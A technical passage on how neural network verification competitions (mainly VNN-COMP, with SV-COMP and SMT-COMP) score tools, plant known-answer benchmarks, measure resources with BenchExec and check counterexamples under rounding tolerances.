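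A network with three ReLU units can take one input between 0 and 1 and output 0 everywhere except on an interval of width 0.002, where the output rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The property "the output stays below 0.5" is false for this network, but 100 evenly spaced samples have only a one in five chance of hitting the interval. An optimiser that follows the slope doesn't help outside the interval, because the output is flat there. About 1,000 samples would reliably find the spike, but with five inputs and a spike of the same width in every direction, it would take more than 10¹³.

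On ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, SobolBox claimed 115 proofs and found 42 violations. It received no penalty and scored 84.4 out of 100. SuperSimple, which reports unsat only when its bounds prove the property, scored 49.5. Three other tools solved all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 violations, so SobolBox's 115 claims were almost certainly all right, even though they were guesses.

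The networks in the cGAN benchmark generate an image of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the image. SobolBox received credit for 9 unsat answers and 10 counterexamples on the 21 instances, and the organisers penalised its other two answers. This gave it 190 − 300 = −110 points, which became a score of 0. If it had answered unknown on those two instances, it would have scored 95.

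α,β-CROWN found 12 violations in this benchmark, proved eight properties and left one instance open. SobolBox's two penalised answers were therefore probably on instances with a real counterexample. It either missed the counterexample and claimed unsat, or submitted an invalid point. One of its nine credited unsat answers was probably on the instance that α,β-CROWN left open. Nothing in the results shows whether that answer is right.

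SobolBox received credit for 204 unsat answers in the regular track, 203 of them on networks with at most five inputs. Sampling seems to work well on such small input spaces, but these results are little evidence that it would on larger ones. SobolBox reported no proofs on the safeNLP benchmark, which has 30 inputs.

### Instances built with a known answer

Some proposers construct instances whose correct verdict they know before any tool runs. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, the set of translated formulas from the first section, contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables each. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLU units, and two outputs.

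The three clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b" from the first section show how such an encoding can work. One ReLU unit per clause measures whether the clause fails:

- u₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b) for "a or b"
- u₂ = max(0, a − b) for "not a or b"
- u₃ = max(0, b − a) for "a or not b"

When a and b are 0 or 1, each unit outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is y₁ = 1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃, so it is 1 only if every clause is true. The other 2v units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. For the variable a, the difference max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. The second output y₂ is the sum of these differences for a and b.

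The specification requires a point with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Adding the clause "not a or not b", whose unit is u₄ = max(0, a + b − 1), makes the formula unsatisfiable.

| a | b | y₁ with three clauses | y₁ with four clauses | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three clauses, a = b = 1 is a counterexample, so the correct verdict is sat. With four clauses, no combination of zeros and ones is a counterexample. The point a = b = ½ still gives y₁ = 1 but fails the constraint on y₂, so the correct verdict is unsat. A verifier that mishandled the constraint on y₂ could report this point as a counterexample.

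In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one. The published penalty totals combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not show which of these caused the penalties.

SAT ReLU tests tools on small artificial networks, where direct search can often find the satisfying assignments. SobolBox found 49 of the 50. Verifiers typically start with a gradient attack, and if it succeeds, they never run the code that proves properties. A false proof is therefore more likely to show up on an instance where a counterexample exists but the attack misses it, so Zhou and colleagues train networks whose counterexamples are hard for attacks to find.

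They start with a set of labelled inputs and pick half of them. For each of these, they choose a random point within the allowed distance ε and a random wrong class. Training then has two goals. The network should assign the wrong class to the chosen point, and it should classify correctly at every point that an attack finds around any of the inputs. These goals conflict, so Zhou and colleagues made two adjustments:

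- **A limited margin.** Training stops pushing once the wrong class leads by a fixed amount λ at the chosen point. A larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find.
- **A memory of recent attacks.** Training only against the newest attack tended to undo the defence against older ones, so they kept the attack points from several recent rounds and trained on those as well.

After training, they ran a stronger attack and discarded every instance where it found a counterexample, as well as those where the chosen point had not become one. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The inputs without a planted counterexample stay in the benchmark, so developers cannot assume every property is false.

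The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Several of the benchmark's developers also work on α,β-CROWN, so they found errors in their own tool. A verifier that passes may still be unsound, because the benchmark can only reveal bugs that affect the networks it contains.

VNN-COMP uses its own SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team based on this work. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and five tools each proved 14 properties. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and scored 0. α,β-CROWN answered all 60 instances but received one penalty, its only one in the regular track, and finished behind Vibecheck.

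The organisers have not yet used the known answers for scoring. Ladner and colleagues write only that they will explore doing so. Until the organisers use them, a false proof on SoundnessBench is not penalised if no tool finds the counterexample, even though the proposers know it. A simple fix would be to enter the planted counterexamples as the answers of an extra, unranked tool. The existing burden-of-proof rule would then penalise every false proof on those instances.

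Tools can also avoid these tests. SobolBox, the only tool whose developer calls its unsat claims unsound, did not take part in SoundnessBench. It also claimed no proofs on SAT ReLU, because on benchmarks with binary inputs it switches to a search that never reports unsat. Neither of the two benchmarks with known answers therefore tested its unsat claims. Organisers could require tools to take part in such benchmarks to receive points for unsat answers elsewhere.

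### Comparing bounds with concrete runs

Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui instead check a verifier's bounds against concrete values in *Detecting unsoundness in neural network verifiers via concrete-abstract consistency* (2026). Ladner and colleagues describe a check of this kind in ACT, whose team includes Sui. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with the bounds its verifier has computed. If a concrete value lies outside the bounds, the verifier is unsound.

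In the small network from the first section, the hidden unit h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a bug makes the verifier compute an upper bound of 0.5. Running the network at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 exposes the bug, because it gives h₁ = 1, which exceeds that bound. This check doesn't require knowing whether the property holds, and it can find the error even if the verifier's final verdict is correct. It is therefore useful on benchmarks such as ViT, where no counterexamples are available.

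The check needs access to the verifier's internal bounds, so organisers cannot apply it to a tool that returns only a verdict. It can also miss small errors. If the faulty bound on h₁ were 0.999, only samples very close to the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would exceed it. The networks in the ViT benchmark have 3,072 inputs, and random samples are unlikely to come near the most extreme values. Samples that stay within the bounds are therefore some evidence for ACT's 200 claimed proofs, but they cannot confirm them.

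## Running the tools under controlled resources

A verdict earns points only if it arrives within the time limit, so organisers have to time each tool and stop it at the limit. Many researchers do this with a short script that starts the tool and reads the clock, but for solvers and verifiers such a script can report wrong times without any visible error. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2017) explain why in *Reliable benchmarking*, and describe how their program BenchExec avoids the problem.

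### What a simple script gets wrong

On Linux, the `time` command reports wall time, which is elapsed time, and CPU time, which is processor time summed over all cores. A tool that keeps two cores busy for 10 seconds has a wall time of 10 seconds and a CPU time of 20 seconds.

The reported CPU time can be far too low if the tool starts other programs (child processes), because Linux adds a child's CPU time to its parent's total only if the child has ended and the parent has waited for it. For example, a software verifier may start an SMT solver, send it queries, and kill it without waiting once the analysis is finished. The measurement then omits the solver's CPU time. This happened in SV-COMP 2013 with a verifier that combined several analyses. The organisers noticed only by chance that its times were too low, and they had to rerun it with a patch that made it wait for its children.

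The usual command for limiting memory, `ulimit`, limits each process separately, so a tool with five processes can use five times the allowed memory. It also counts the address space a program reserves, which may be much larger than the memory it uses, so it can stop a tool that is well within the limit. Some scripts instead check memory use at regular intervals, but they miss short peaks, and if they add up the memory use of all processes, they count shared memory several times.

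When a tool exceeds its limit, a script that kills only the main process may leave child processes running, which then take cores and memory from the next tool. Some developers try to clean up their tool's processes themselves, which can make things worse. *Reliable Benchmarking* (Wendler, Beyer and Löwe, 2026) shows part of a start script from an SV-COMP verifier that kills every process named z3, minisat or yices, three well-known solvers, including any that belong to other runs on the same machine.

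Files can also carry over from one run to the next. A tool that saves intermediate results in the user's home directory may solve a later instance faster because of an earlier one, so its result depends on the order of the instances. Leftover files can also slow a tool down. Wendler and colleagues mention one that took 10 seconds longer to start on some machines without its developers knowing. That delay would use up half the time limit on VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark.

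### How much parallel runs disturb each other

Organisers with thousands of runs want to start several at once on each machine, but these runs share hardware. With hyperthreading, Linux sees each physical core as two virtual cores, although both use the same calculating units. Physical cores often share a large cache (fast memory on the chip) and the connection to main memory. In a machine with two processors, each processor usually has its own memory and takes longer to reach the other's.

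Beyer and colleagues measured these effects with CPAchecker, a software verifier, on a machine with two eight-core Intel processors. They gave each run one virtual core, 4 GB of memory and 900 seconds of CPU time. They ran it on 4,011 C programs and added up the CPU time for the 2,414 it solved.

| Better arrangement | Worse arrangement | Total CPU time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs on separate physical cores | Two runs sharing one physical core | 16 h → 25 h | 53% |
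| One run on a processor | Eight runs on the same processor | 16 h → 20 h | 22% |
| One run, with Turbo Boost on | Eight runs, with Turbo Boost on | 13 h → 18 h | 39% |
| 16 runs, each using nearby memory | 16 runs, each using the other processor's memory | 23 h → 24 h | 6.8% |
| Eight runs on one processor | Eight runs on each of two processors | 20 h → 22 h | 14% |

Turbo Boost raises the processor's clock speed when few cores are busy. On one machine, a single busy core could run at 3.4 GHz, but eight busy cores could run only at 3.0 GHz, so a run became slower when other runs started beside it.

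Beyer and colleagues could not explain the 14% increase from using the second processor. The increase did not appear on two machines with AMD processors, or with a program that computed digits of π and needed little memory. They warn that these percentages do not carry over to other tools or machines. The experiment shows only that such errors occur and can be large.

These errors can change a ranking because they affect some tools more than others. Competition for memory bandwidth slows a tool that uses a lot of memory more than one whose data fits in the cache. The errors can also turn a solved instance into a timeout. If a run needs 600 seconds of CPU time on its own core and sharing the core adds 53%, it needs 918 seconds and exceeds SV-COMP's 900-second limit.

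### How BenchExec runs a tool

BenchExec has a program for single runs, `runexec`, and another, `benchexec`, that starts many runs and calls `runexec` for each. A single run could look like this:

```
runexec --timelimit 900s --memlimit 15GB --cores 0-3
        --memoryNodes 0 -- ./verifier program.c
```

The command limits the verifier to 900 seconds of CPU time, 15 GB of memory, four virtual cores and memory bank 0. For a whole set of runs, `benchexec` chooses the cores and memory itself. It reads from Linux which virtual cores share a physical core and which memory is close to them, because core numbering differs between machines. On a machine with two eight-core processors, for example, the first processor may have virtual cores 0 to 7 and 16 to 23. A script that gave a tool cores 0 to 15 would spread it over both processors.

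The program keeps each run on one processor if possible, and puts different runs on different processors or at least on different physical cores. It warns the user if there are more runs than physical cores, or if several runs share a processor while Turbo Boost is on. The developers have to keep updating these rules, since some recent processors have up to three kinds of core that run at different speeds.

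Before the tool starts, BenchExec places it in a control group, a Linux kernel feature that treats a set of processes as one unit. Every child process automatically joins its parent's group and, with the right file permissions, cannot leave it. The kernel adds up the CPU time of the whole group, including children that have already ended, and records its peak memory, counting shared memory only once. The group also fixes which cores the tool may use. The older `taskset` command is less reliable for this because the tool can change the setting. BenchExec has supported the newer second version of control groups since release 3.18.

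BenchExec also runs the tool in a container, which gives a process its own view of the system. Inside the container, the tool cannot see or kill processes from other runs. By default it also has no network connection, so it can't send part of its work to a remote server, where that work would not be measured. The tool can still read the machine's files, but BenchExec redirects everything the tool writes to a temporary layer in memory and deletes this layer after the run. By default, these files count towards the memory limit, so a tool can't avoid the limit by writing its data to files. The user can also hide a directory, make it read-only, or give the tool full access to it.

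The kernel cannot automatically stop a group after a given amount of CPU time, so BenchExec checks the group's total at short intervals. When the time is up, it can freeze every process in the group, send each one a kill signal, and then unfreeze them. Without the freeze, a process could start new children while others were being killed.

BenchExec reports the wall time, CPU time and peak memory. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, a tool used 1.5 seconds of wall time, 2.5 seconds of CPU time and 130 MB of memory. Because its CPU time exceeded its wall time, it must have used more than one core for part of the run. BenchExec also stores the processor model, memory size, operating system, limits and full command line, which a reader needs to repeat the experiment.

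A virtual machine, which simulates a complete computer, would also isolate a tool. The program BenchKit, which some competitions use, starts a new virtual machine for every run, and this takes 40 seconds on average. For the more than 400,000 runs of SV-COMP 2017, Beyer and colleagues calculate that this would have added 190 days of CPU time. A container adds almost no CPU time because the tool runs directly on the machine's kernel.

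Even with controlled resources, the way Linux lays out a program in memory can change its speed from run to run, and BenchExec does not automatically repeat runs to average this out.

### SV-COMP, SMT-COMP and the SAT Competition

SV-COMP and SMT-COMP both run on a cluster of 168 machines at LMU Munich, where the SoSy-Lab research group develops BenchExec. Beyer and Strejček give the 2026 limits for SV-COMP, and Winterer and colleagues give those for SMT-COMP.

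| | Time per run | Memory | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP, verifiers | 15 min CPU time | 15 GB | 4 virtual cores |
| SV-COMP, witness checkers | 1.5 min CPU time for violations, 5 min for proofs | 7 GB | 2 virtual cores |
| SMT-COMP, all tracks except the parallel one | 20 min wall time | about 30 GB | 4 cores |

Whether a competition limits CPU time or wall time affects how much a tool gains from using several cores. An SV-COMP verifier that keeps all four virtual cores busy reaches its CPU time limit after 3 minutes and 45 seconds of wall time, so it gets an answer sooner but can't do more work in total. An SMT-COMP solver that keeps four cores busy can use 80 minutes of CPU time within its 20-minute wall time limit, so it can solve harder instances than a solver that uses only one core. SMT-COMP therefore also computes a score with a limit on CPU time.

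Each machine in the cluster has eight virtual cores and 33 GB of memory. An SMT-COMP solver gets a processor to itself, whereas two verifiers would fit on one machine under the SV-COMP limits. If the organisers run two at once, the verifiers share a cache and a memory connection. In the CPAchecker experiment, the slowdown grew roughly linearly with the number of simultaneous runs. A second run added only about 3%, which is small given that running two at once finishes the work in about half the time.

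SV-COMP needs many machines, because a single verifier that timed out on every C task would use 379 days of CPU time. BenchExec works on one machine at a time, so the same research group wrote BenchCloud, which distributes the runs over many machines, installs the tools, cleans up and collects the results. BenchExec still does the measuring on each machine. In the Dagstuhl report by Fichte and colleagues, Dirk Beyer says BenchCloud can use hundreds of machines. SV-COMP, SMT-COMP and Test-Comp, a competition for tools that generate software tests, all use it.

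SMT-COMP moved to this cluster in 2024. It previously ran on StarExec, a web service from the universities of Iowa and Miami that ran logic solvers for many research communities. Bobot, Bromberger and Jonáš (2024) explain in *19th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2024)* that the Iowa cluster was about to shut down. They chose BenchExec because similar competitions already used it and because an academic group runs the cluster, so its conditions were less likely to change at short notice.

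The machines used after the move had less memory, so the organisers reduced the memory limit to 30 GB. They would also have had to restrict the size of proofs, which was one of three reasons they gave for ending an experimental track on proofs. The method of measurement changed as well. StarExec relied on a program called runsolver, which Beyer and colleagues had criticised for the same weaknesses as simple scripts. SMT-COMP times from before and after 2024 therefore come from different machines and different ways of measuring.

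A shared cluster lets competitions avoid building their own, but a fault in it can disrupt all of them. During the final runs of SV-COMP 2026, a broken network switch made about a third of the cluster unavailable. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar noted that many organisers maintain their own machines because university computing centres do not offer a stable and repeatable environment for such tools. They discussed a shared European infrastructure. Geoff Sutcliffe of the University of Miami is rebuilding StarExec from containers so that anyone can run it on a laptop, a university cluster or AWS.

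Wendler and colleagues also name the SAT Competition as a user of BenchExec, but do not specify which tracks use it. BenchExec cannot control the whole of a solver that runs across several machines, although it could measure the part on each machine.

### VNN-COMP: equal cost instead of equal hardware

The older competitions normally give all tools in a track the same machine. VNN-COMP's organisers instead let each team choose one of three AWS machine types, which they describe as equal in cost.

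| AWS machine type | Virtual cores | Memory | Graphics card | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |

Running every tool on the same type of machine would favour some methods over others. Many neural network verifiers use a graphics card (GPU) to compute bounds for thousands of subproblems at once, while others work through the cases on ordinary processor cores. The first kind would lose most of their speed on a machine without a GPU, and the second would leave the most expensive part of a GPU machine idle. Price gives a common measure for different machines, and it suits a user with a fixed budget who wants to know which tool will solve the most instances.

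Because the tools run on different machines, the results mix the quality of a method with the quality of its hardware. In 2026 the top eight tools all ran on the g5 machine. The three tools without a GPU came 9th, 11th and 12th, but this is weak evidence about the effect of GPUs, because two of them were SuperSimple and SobolBox, which may have ranked low on any hardware. The ranking does not show how far α,β-CROWN would have fallen without a GPU. Its developers state that it also runs on CPUs, so the organisers could test this by running it on the m5 machine for a sample of instances.

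AWS also sets machine prices partly according to demand, and it may charge the same for two machines that differ greatly in the resources verifiers need. The p3 machine has fewer cores, less memory and a smaller graphics card than the g5 machine, so it's not surprising that no team chose the p3. If AWS replaces a machine type with a faster one, every tool run on the new one improves without any change in method, which makes it hard to measure progress from year to year.

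If all 13 tools used up every time limit in the regular track, they would need about 70 days of rented machine time. Ladner and colleagues mention the high cost of running all submissions on AWS as a reason for publishing their evaluation platform in 2026. A team can now install the platform on its own server and run the benchmarks in a Docker container, as in the real competition. This lets teams find installation errors without using the organisers' budget, and the platform may allow VNN-COMP to leave AWS later. However, a test on a server with a different graphics card cannot show whether the tool will finish in time on the competition machine.

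AWS machines are usually virtual machines that may share a physical computer with other customers. The organisers can't control what those customers run, so the cache and memory effects from the CPAchecker experiment could occur even if the organisers run one tool at a time. VNN-COMP gives no bonus for speed, so this probably matters less there than in competitions that do. A slowdown changes a score only if it pushes a tool over the time limit.

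### Correcting for start-up time

Unlike SV-COMP and SMT-COMP, VNN-COMP subtracts each tool's startup overhead from its run time before comparing that time with the limit. Many neural network verifiers take several seconds to load their libraries and prepare the graphics card before analysis begins. The organisers measure this overhead by running each tool on trivial networks and taking the shortest time, since other activity on the machine can only slow startup.

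In 2026 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the correction, ACT would have had only 9.1 seconds of safeNLP's 20-second limit left for verification, and nnenum 19.1. With the correction, both get 20. On a 15-minute SV-COMP task, 10.9 seconds would be about 1% of the limit, so there is little reason to correct for it there.

Correcting for startup time suits a competition about verification methods, because startup time depends more on the software around a method than on the method itself. But users still have to wait. Starting ACT once for each of safeNLP's 1,080 instances takes about 3.3 hours, over half the benchmark's 6-hour budget. Since the ranking excludes this time, developers have little reason to reduce it. A tool that loaded its libraries once and then checked all the properties would be much more useful on such a benchmark, but VNN-COMP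 runs each instance separately.

The measurement is also imperfect. Loading a large network such as VGGNet16 takes longer than loading a trivial one, and the extra time counts against the limit. A team could also make its tool pause on trivial networks to gain extra seconds on every real instance. Nothing suggests that any team has done this. In a comparison with money at stake, organisers could prevent it by capping the correction or checking how the time was spent.

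### Graphics cards and BenchExec

BenchExec's 2017 design excludes tools that compute on GPUs. Beyer and colleagues explained that GPUs vary much more than CPUs do and have no common interface for measuring their resource use. They named GPU support as possible future work. The 2026 overview by Wendler and colleagues lists limits for CPU time, wall time and memory, and does not mention GPUs. VNN-COMP uses its own software to run the tools.

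CPU time would be a poor measure for neural network verifiers because it leaves out work done on the GPU. VNN-COMP uses wall time, which covers work on both the CPU and the GPU. The organisers also don't need to set a GPU memory limit as long as each tool has a GPU to itself, since the tool can't use more memory than the GPU has.

BenchExec would still be useful, even though it doesn't measure GPU memory. A child process that survives a timeout can keep its GPU memory, and the next instance may then fail because the card is full. BenchExec kills the whole control group, which should free that memory. The VNN-COMP rules don't require removing leftover processes or files between instances, and they set no memory limit below the machine's total memory. Beyer and colleagues recommend an explicit memory limit in every experiment, because otherwise the memory available to a tool depends on what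 else is running.

Someone comparing neural network verifiers on their own machines could therefore use BenchExec for the processor and record graphics card use with the manufacturer's tools. They would have to give the container access to the card, and to the network for any tool whose commercial licence requires a server connection. Docker alone isolates a tool and can limit its resources, but it is not designed for careful measurement or for assigning cores to parallel runs. Wendler and colleagues suggest running BenchExec inside a container made with Podman, which is similar to Docker, and they plan direct support for such container images.

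### What others can rerun afterwards

Beyer and colleagues call an experiment replicable if another team can get the same results later on the same hardware with the same software versions. SV-COMP does the most to preserve the software. For 2026 its organisers published eight archives on Zenodo, a public repository that gives each upload a permanent identifier and keeps its content unchanged. The archives contain the tasks, results, tools and witnesses, the witness format's definition, and the programs that ran the competition, including BenchExec and BenchCloud. Each tool's licence must let anyone rerun the tool and publish the results.

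Since 2024, SMT-COMP has required teams to upload their final solvers to Zenodo. It also publishes the scripts that select instances and compute scores, and identifies a Docker image with the same software as the competition machines. Developers can use that image to check that a solver starts correctly before submitting it.

VNN-COMP keeps its benchmarks, results and evaluation platform in public GitHub repositories, where teams also discuss the rules and submit their tools. These repositories are easy to use and record every change, but their owners can alter or delete them, and the tools are spread over the teams' own repositories. If a team deletes its repository after the competition, its results could become impossible to reproduce. Uploading a copy of every submitted tool to Zenodo would solve this with little effort, at least for tools whose licences allow it. Some tools also depend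 on commercial software, so even a complete archive would not let everyone rerun every tool.

Anyone can rent the type of AWS machine used in VNN-COMP for a few hours, as long as AWS offers it, whereas repeating an SV-COMP measurement exactly requires a computer with the same Intel processor. For others to repeat a VNN-COMP measurement this way, its archive would have to record the machine type and the versions of the graphics driver and numerical libraries, because a change in the driver or libraries can affect a verifier's speed and the rounding of its results.

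## Checking counterexamples

A tool that reports a violation can support the claim with a single example. Solutions to SAT formulas are the easiest to check, because the checker only substitutes the values into the clauses. The work grows only with the length of the formula and involves no rounding, so two correct checkers always agree.

Checking a counterexample gets harder when it contains real numbers, describes a program run or must be evaluated on a neural network. Much of VNN-COMP's ranking depends on this check. Of the 3,164 regular instances that α,β-CROWN solved in 2026, 1,182 were violations.

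### Models in SMT-COMP

SMT-COMP has a Model-Validation Track for satisfiable instances. The solver has 20 minutes to answer sat and print a model, which defines every symbol the formula declares. A separate program, Dolmen, then evaluates the formula under that model. Winterer and colleagues expected to allow about 15 minutes for this step.

Some of the declared symbols can be functions. For example, one model of the formula f(x) = 1, f(y) = 2 and x < y sets x = 0 and y = 1, and defines f(z) as 1 when z = 0 and as 2 otherwise. Dolmen computes f(0) and f(1) from this definition and confirms that all three conditions hold.

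| Solver's response | Dolmen's result | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| sat, with a complete model that satisfies the formula | VALID | One instance solved |
| sat, with a model that does not satisfy the formula | INVALID | One error |
| unsat | INVALID | One error |
| unknown, no response, or an incomplete model | UNKNOWN | None |

The SMT-COMP rules are inconsistent about incomplete models. The scoring section treats them as in the table, but an earlier section counts a model as erroneous if it leaves out a definition. SMT-COMP ranks solvers by errors first, so under the earlier section one incomplete model could put a solver below every solver without errors.

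The track covers only formulas without quantifiers. To check a formula that starts with "for every x", the checker would have to reason about infinitely many values instead of evaluating the formula once. In 2026 the divisions with nonlinear arithmetic, arrays and datatypes were still experimental, and their models need additional syntax. For example, the solutions of x · x = 2 are irrational, so no finite decimal satisfies the equation, and the solver has to describe x another way, such as the root of t² − 2 between 1 and 2.

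Undefined operations also complicate checking. The SMT-LIB standard does not fix the value of a real number divided by zero. The formula x = 0 and 1/x = 5 is therefore satisfiable, since a solver may set 1/0 to 5. A model that defines only the declared symbols cannot record this value, and a checker that assumes 1/0 is 0 would reject a correct answer.

Floating-point arithmetic has similar gaps. SMT-LIB does not specify the result of converting a floating-point number to an integer type too small to hold it, or whether the minimum of +0 and −0 is +0 or −0. The track's 2026 list of logics includes no floating-point logic. Winterer and colleagues do not explain why, but a checker for one would have to handle these cases and reproduce every rounding step.

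### Violation witnesses in SV-COMP

A counterexample for a program describes a run. In the absolute-value function from the first section, the run starts with x = −2,147,483,648, takes the branch for negative numbers and overflows when it negates x. A verifier records the run in a violation witness, and another program, called a validator, uses the witness to try to find the violation again.

In version 1.0 of the witness format, the witness is a graph stored in an XML-based file. Each edge corresponds to a step in the program and can give a source line, specify which branch the run takes or restrict the value of a variable. A marked node represents the violation. The file also identifies the program and the property, so that a validator does not apply the witness to the wrong task.

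Version 2.0 replaces the graph with a list of waypoints in YAML, a text format that people can read. Each waypoint gives a position in the source code and what has to happen there. For the absolute-value function, the list could require that x is −2,147,483,648 before the test, that the run then takes the branch for negative numbers, and that the violation occurs at the negation. A witness can also contain waypoints that the run must avoid.

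Some validators turn the input values into a test, compile the program and run it. This is fast, but the witness has to contain concrete values. Other validators analyse the program in the same way as a verifier but follow only the paths that the witness allows. They can fill in missing values, which takes longer. A witness that contains almost no detail may be correct and still useless, because the validator has to repeat the whole search. Validators for violations get only 1.5 minutes of CPU time, a tenth of the verifier's limit, so a verifier has to include enough detail to keep the search short.

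Since 2021, a correct result that no validator confirms has earned no points in the categories where SV-COMP applies validation. This gives developers a strong reason to write useful witnesses, but a verifier can also lose points because the validators are weak. SV-COMP reduces this risk by running several validators and accepting a result if one of them confirms it.

Validators can also make mistakes, so SV-COMP ranks them in a separate track, where the organisers run them on witnesses that the verifiers wrote. If a witness claims a violation in a program whose expected result is "true", the witness must be wrong, and a validator that confirms it loses points. A witness that agrees with the expected result is harder to judge, because it could still describe a path that does not lead to the violation. The scoring gives wrong witnesses extra weight, so a validator can't do well by confirming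 everything.

VNN-COMP has a single checker. Its organisers could test it in a similar way, by giving it counterexamples they know to be invalid, such as points just outside the input box.

### VNN-COMP's rules up to 2025

A counterexample in VNN-COMP is a text file in a format similar to VNN-LIB. For the small network from the first section, whose output is the distance between its two inputs, it could look like this:

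```
sat
((X_0 1.0)
 (X_1 0.0)
 (Y_0 1.0))
```

The competition's reports give different years for this format's introduction. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes it as new in 2022, while the 2025 and 2026 reports date it to 2021.

The sources don't give a clear year in which counterexamples became mandatory. Under the 2022 rules, a tool that claimed a violation needed a valid counterexample if another tool disagreed. Taken literally, this means that no counterexample was needed when all tools agreed. Ladner and colleagues list the requirement of a witness in disagreements among the improvements made for 2026, although it was already in the 2022 rules. Their table of penalties counts missing counterexamples together with incorrect results. So a disputed claim of a violation has needed a counterexample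 since 2022 at the latest, and a tool could lose points for a missing one by 2026 at the latest.

The counterexample file is supposed to contain the network's inputs and outputs. In 2025, some tools left out the outputs or reported values that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, which the organisers use to run the networks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the rules were unclear about how to handle this. The organisers ignored all reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

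This is a sensible choice because the property is about the network, not the tool's calculation. If the file above listed Y_0 as 0.3, the point would still be a counterexample to "y stays below 0.8", since ONNX Runtime would compute 1.0. The reported outputs could still help developers, because a large difference from the reference value suggests that the tool has misread the network, which could affect its proofs too. The organisers could publish these differences without using them in scoring.

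Small differences between the outputs of a verifier and ONNX Runtime are normal, even if both programs are correct. Most networks use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and the order of the operations affects the rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 before subtracting, and 1 if it subtracts first. A graphics card and an ordinary processor often add the terms of a long sum in different orders. A verifier can therefore find a point that violates the property by a tiny amount, while the output that ONNX Runtime computes for the same point just satisfies it.

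Earlier editions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed a constraint by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues do not give its size. They explain that the tolerance also applied to the region of allowed inputs, which can change the answer to the verification problem.

Suppose a network computes 1,000 · (|x₁ − x₂| − 1.00005) for inputs between 0 and 1, and the property is violated if the output is at least 0. The largest output within these bounds is −0.05, for example at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, so the property holds. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could submit x₁ = 1.0001, x₂ = 0 as a counterexample. The output there is +0.05, which violates the property, but the specification excludes that point. The steeper a network is, the more a small step outside the input bounds can change its output.

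### The 2026 rule

For 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on the inputs and changed what the tolerance on the outputs can do. The check now works as follows:

1. The submitted input has to satisfy the input constraints exactly.
2. ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 runs the network on that input, with ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on the CPU of the machine type that the team chose.
3. The checker compares the resulting output with the original output constraints.

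| Input | Reference output | Classification | Points for the tool | Can it refute another tool's unsat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the constraints | Satisfies the constraints exactly | Correct | 10 | Yes |
| Satisfies the constraints | Misses a constraint by at most 0.0001 | Correct with tolerance | 10 | No |
| Satisfies the constraints | Misses a constraint by more than 0.0001 | Incorrect | Penalty | No |
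| Breaks a constraint | Any | Incorrect | Penalty | No |

To see what the rule does, suppose the network in the previous example computes y = |x₁ − x₂| − 1.00005, without the factor of 1,000. The property is violated if y is at least 0. The maximum of y is −0.00005, so the property holds. Tool A splits the problem into the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂, proves that y never reaches 0 and answers unsat. Tool B finds the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, treats −0.00005 as close enough to 0 and answers sat.

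Suppose the old tolerance was also 0.0001. Tool B's point would then pass as a counterexample, because −0.00005 is above −0.0001, even though Tool A correctly proved that the property holds as written. If the organisers applied the rule for disagreements literally, they would accept B's counterexample and penalise A.

Under the 2026 rule, B's answer counts as correct with tolerance and can no longer lower A's score. But B still gets 10 points for a false claim, the same as A gets for its proof, while a tool that answered unknown would get none. For any property whose true maximum lies between −0.0001 and 0, a tool can earn the full score by finding an input near the maximum, without proving anything.

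The same rule can also let a wrong proof earn points. Suppose the true maximum is +0.00005, so the property is violated and A's proof is wrong, but ONNX Runtime computes −0.00002 because of rounding. The checker again classifies B's counterexample as correct with tolerance, and A keeps its points.

Something like this seems to have happened in the 2026 extended track. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances of the adaptive cruise control benchmark, with 34 proofs and 16 violations. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 violations, so each must have found at least one on an instance that α,β-CROWN claimed to have proven. None of the three tools received a penalty, so the extra counterexamples were probably correct only with tolerance.

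Ladner and colleagues write that only exact counterexamples received the regular score, but three sentences later that those within the tolerance received full points. The points on this benchmark also help to interpret the rule. Vibecheck got 490 points for 49 answers, so each of its 17 violations must have earned 10. The published results do not show whether α,β-CROWN's proof or the counterexample was right. The effect on the ranking was small, since α,β-CROWN won the extended track by 600 points to 574.

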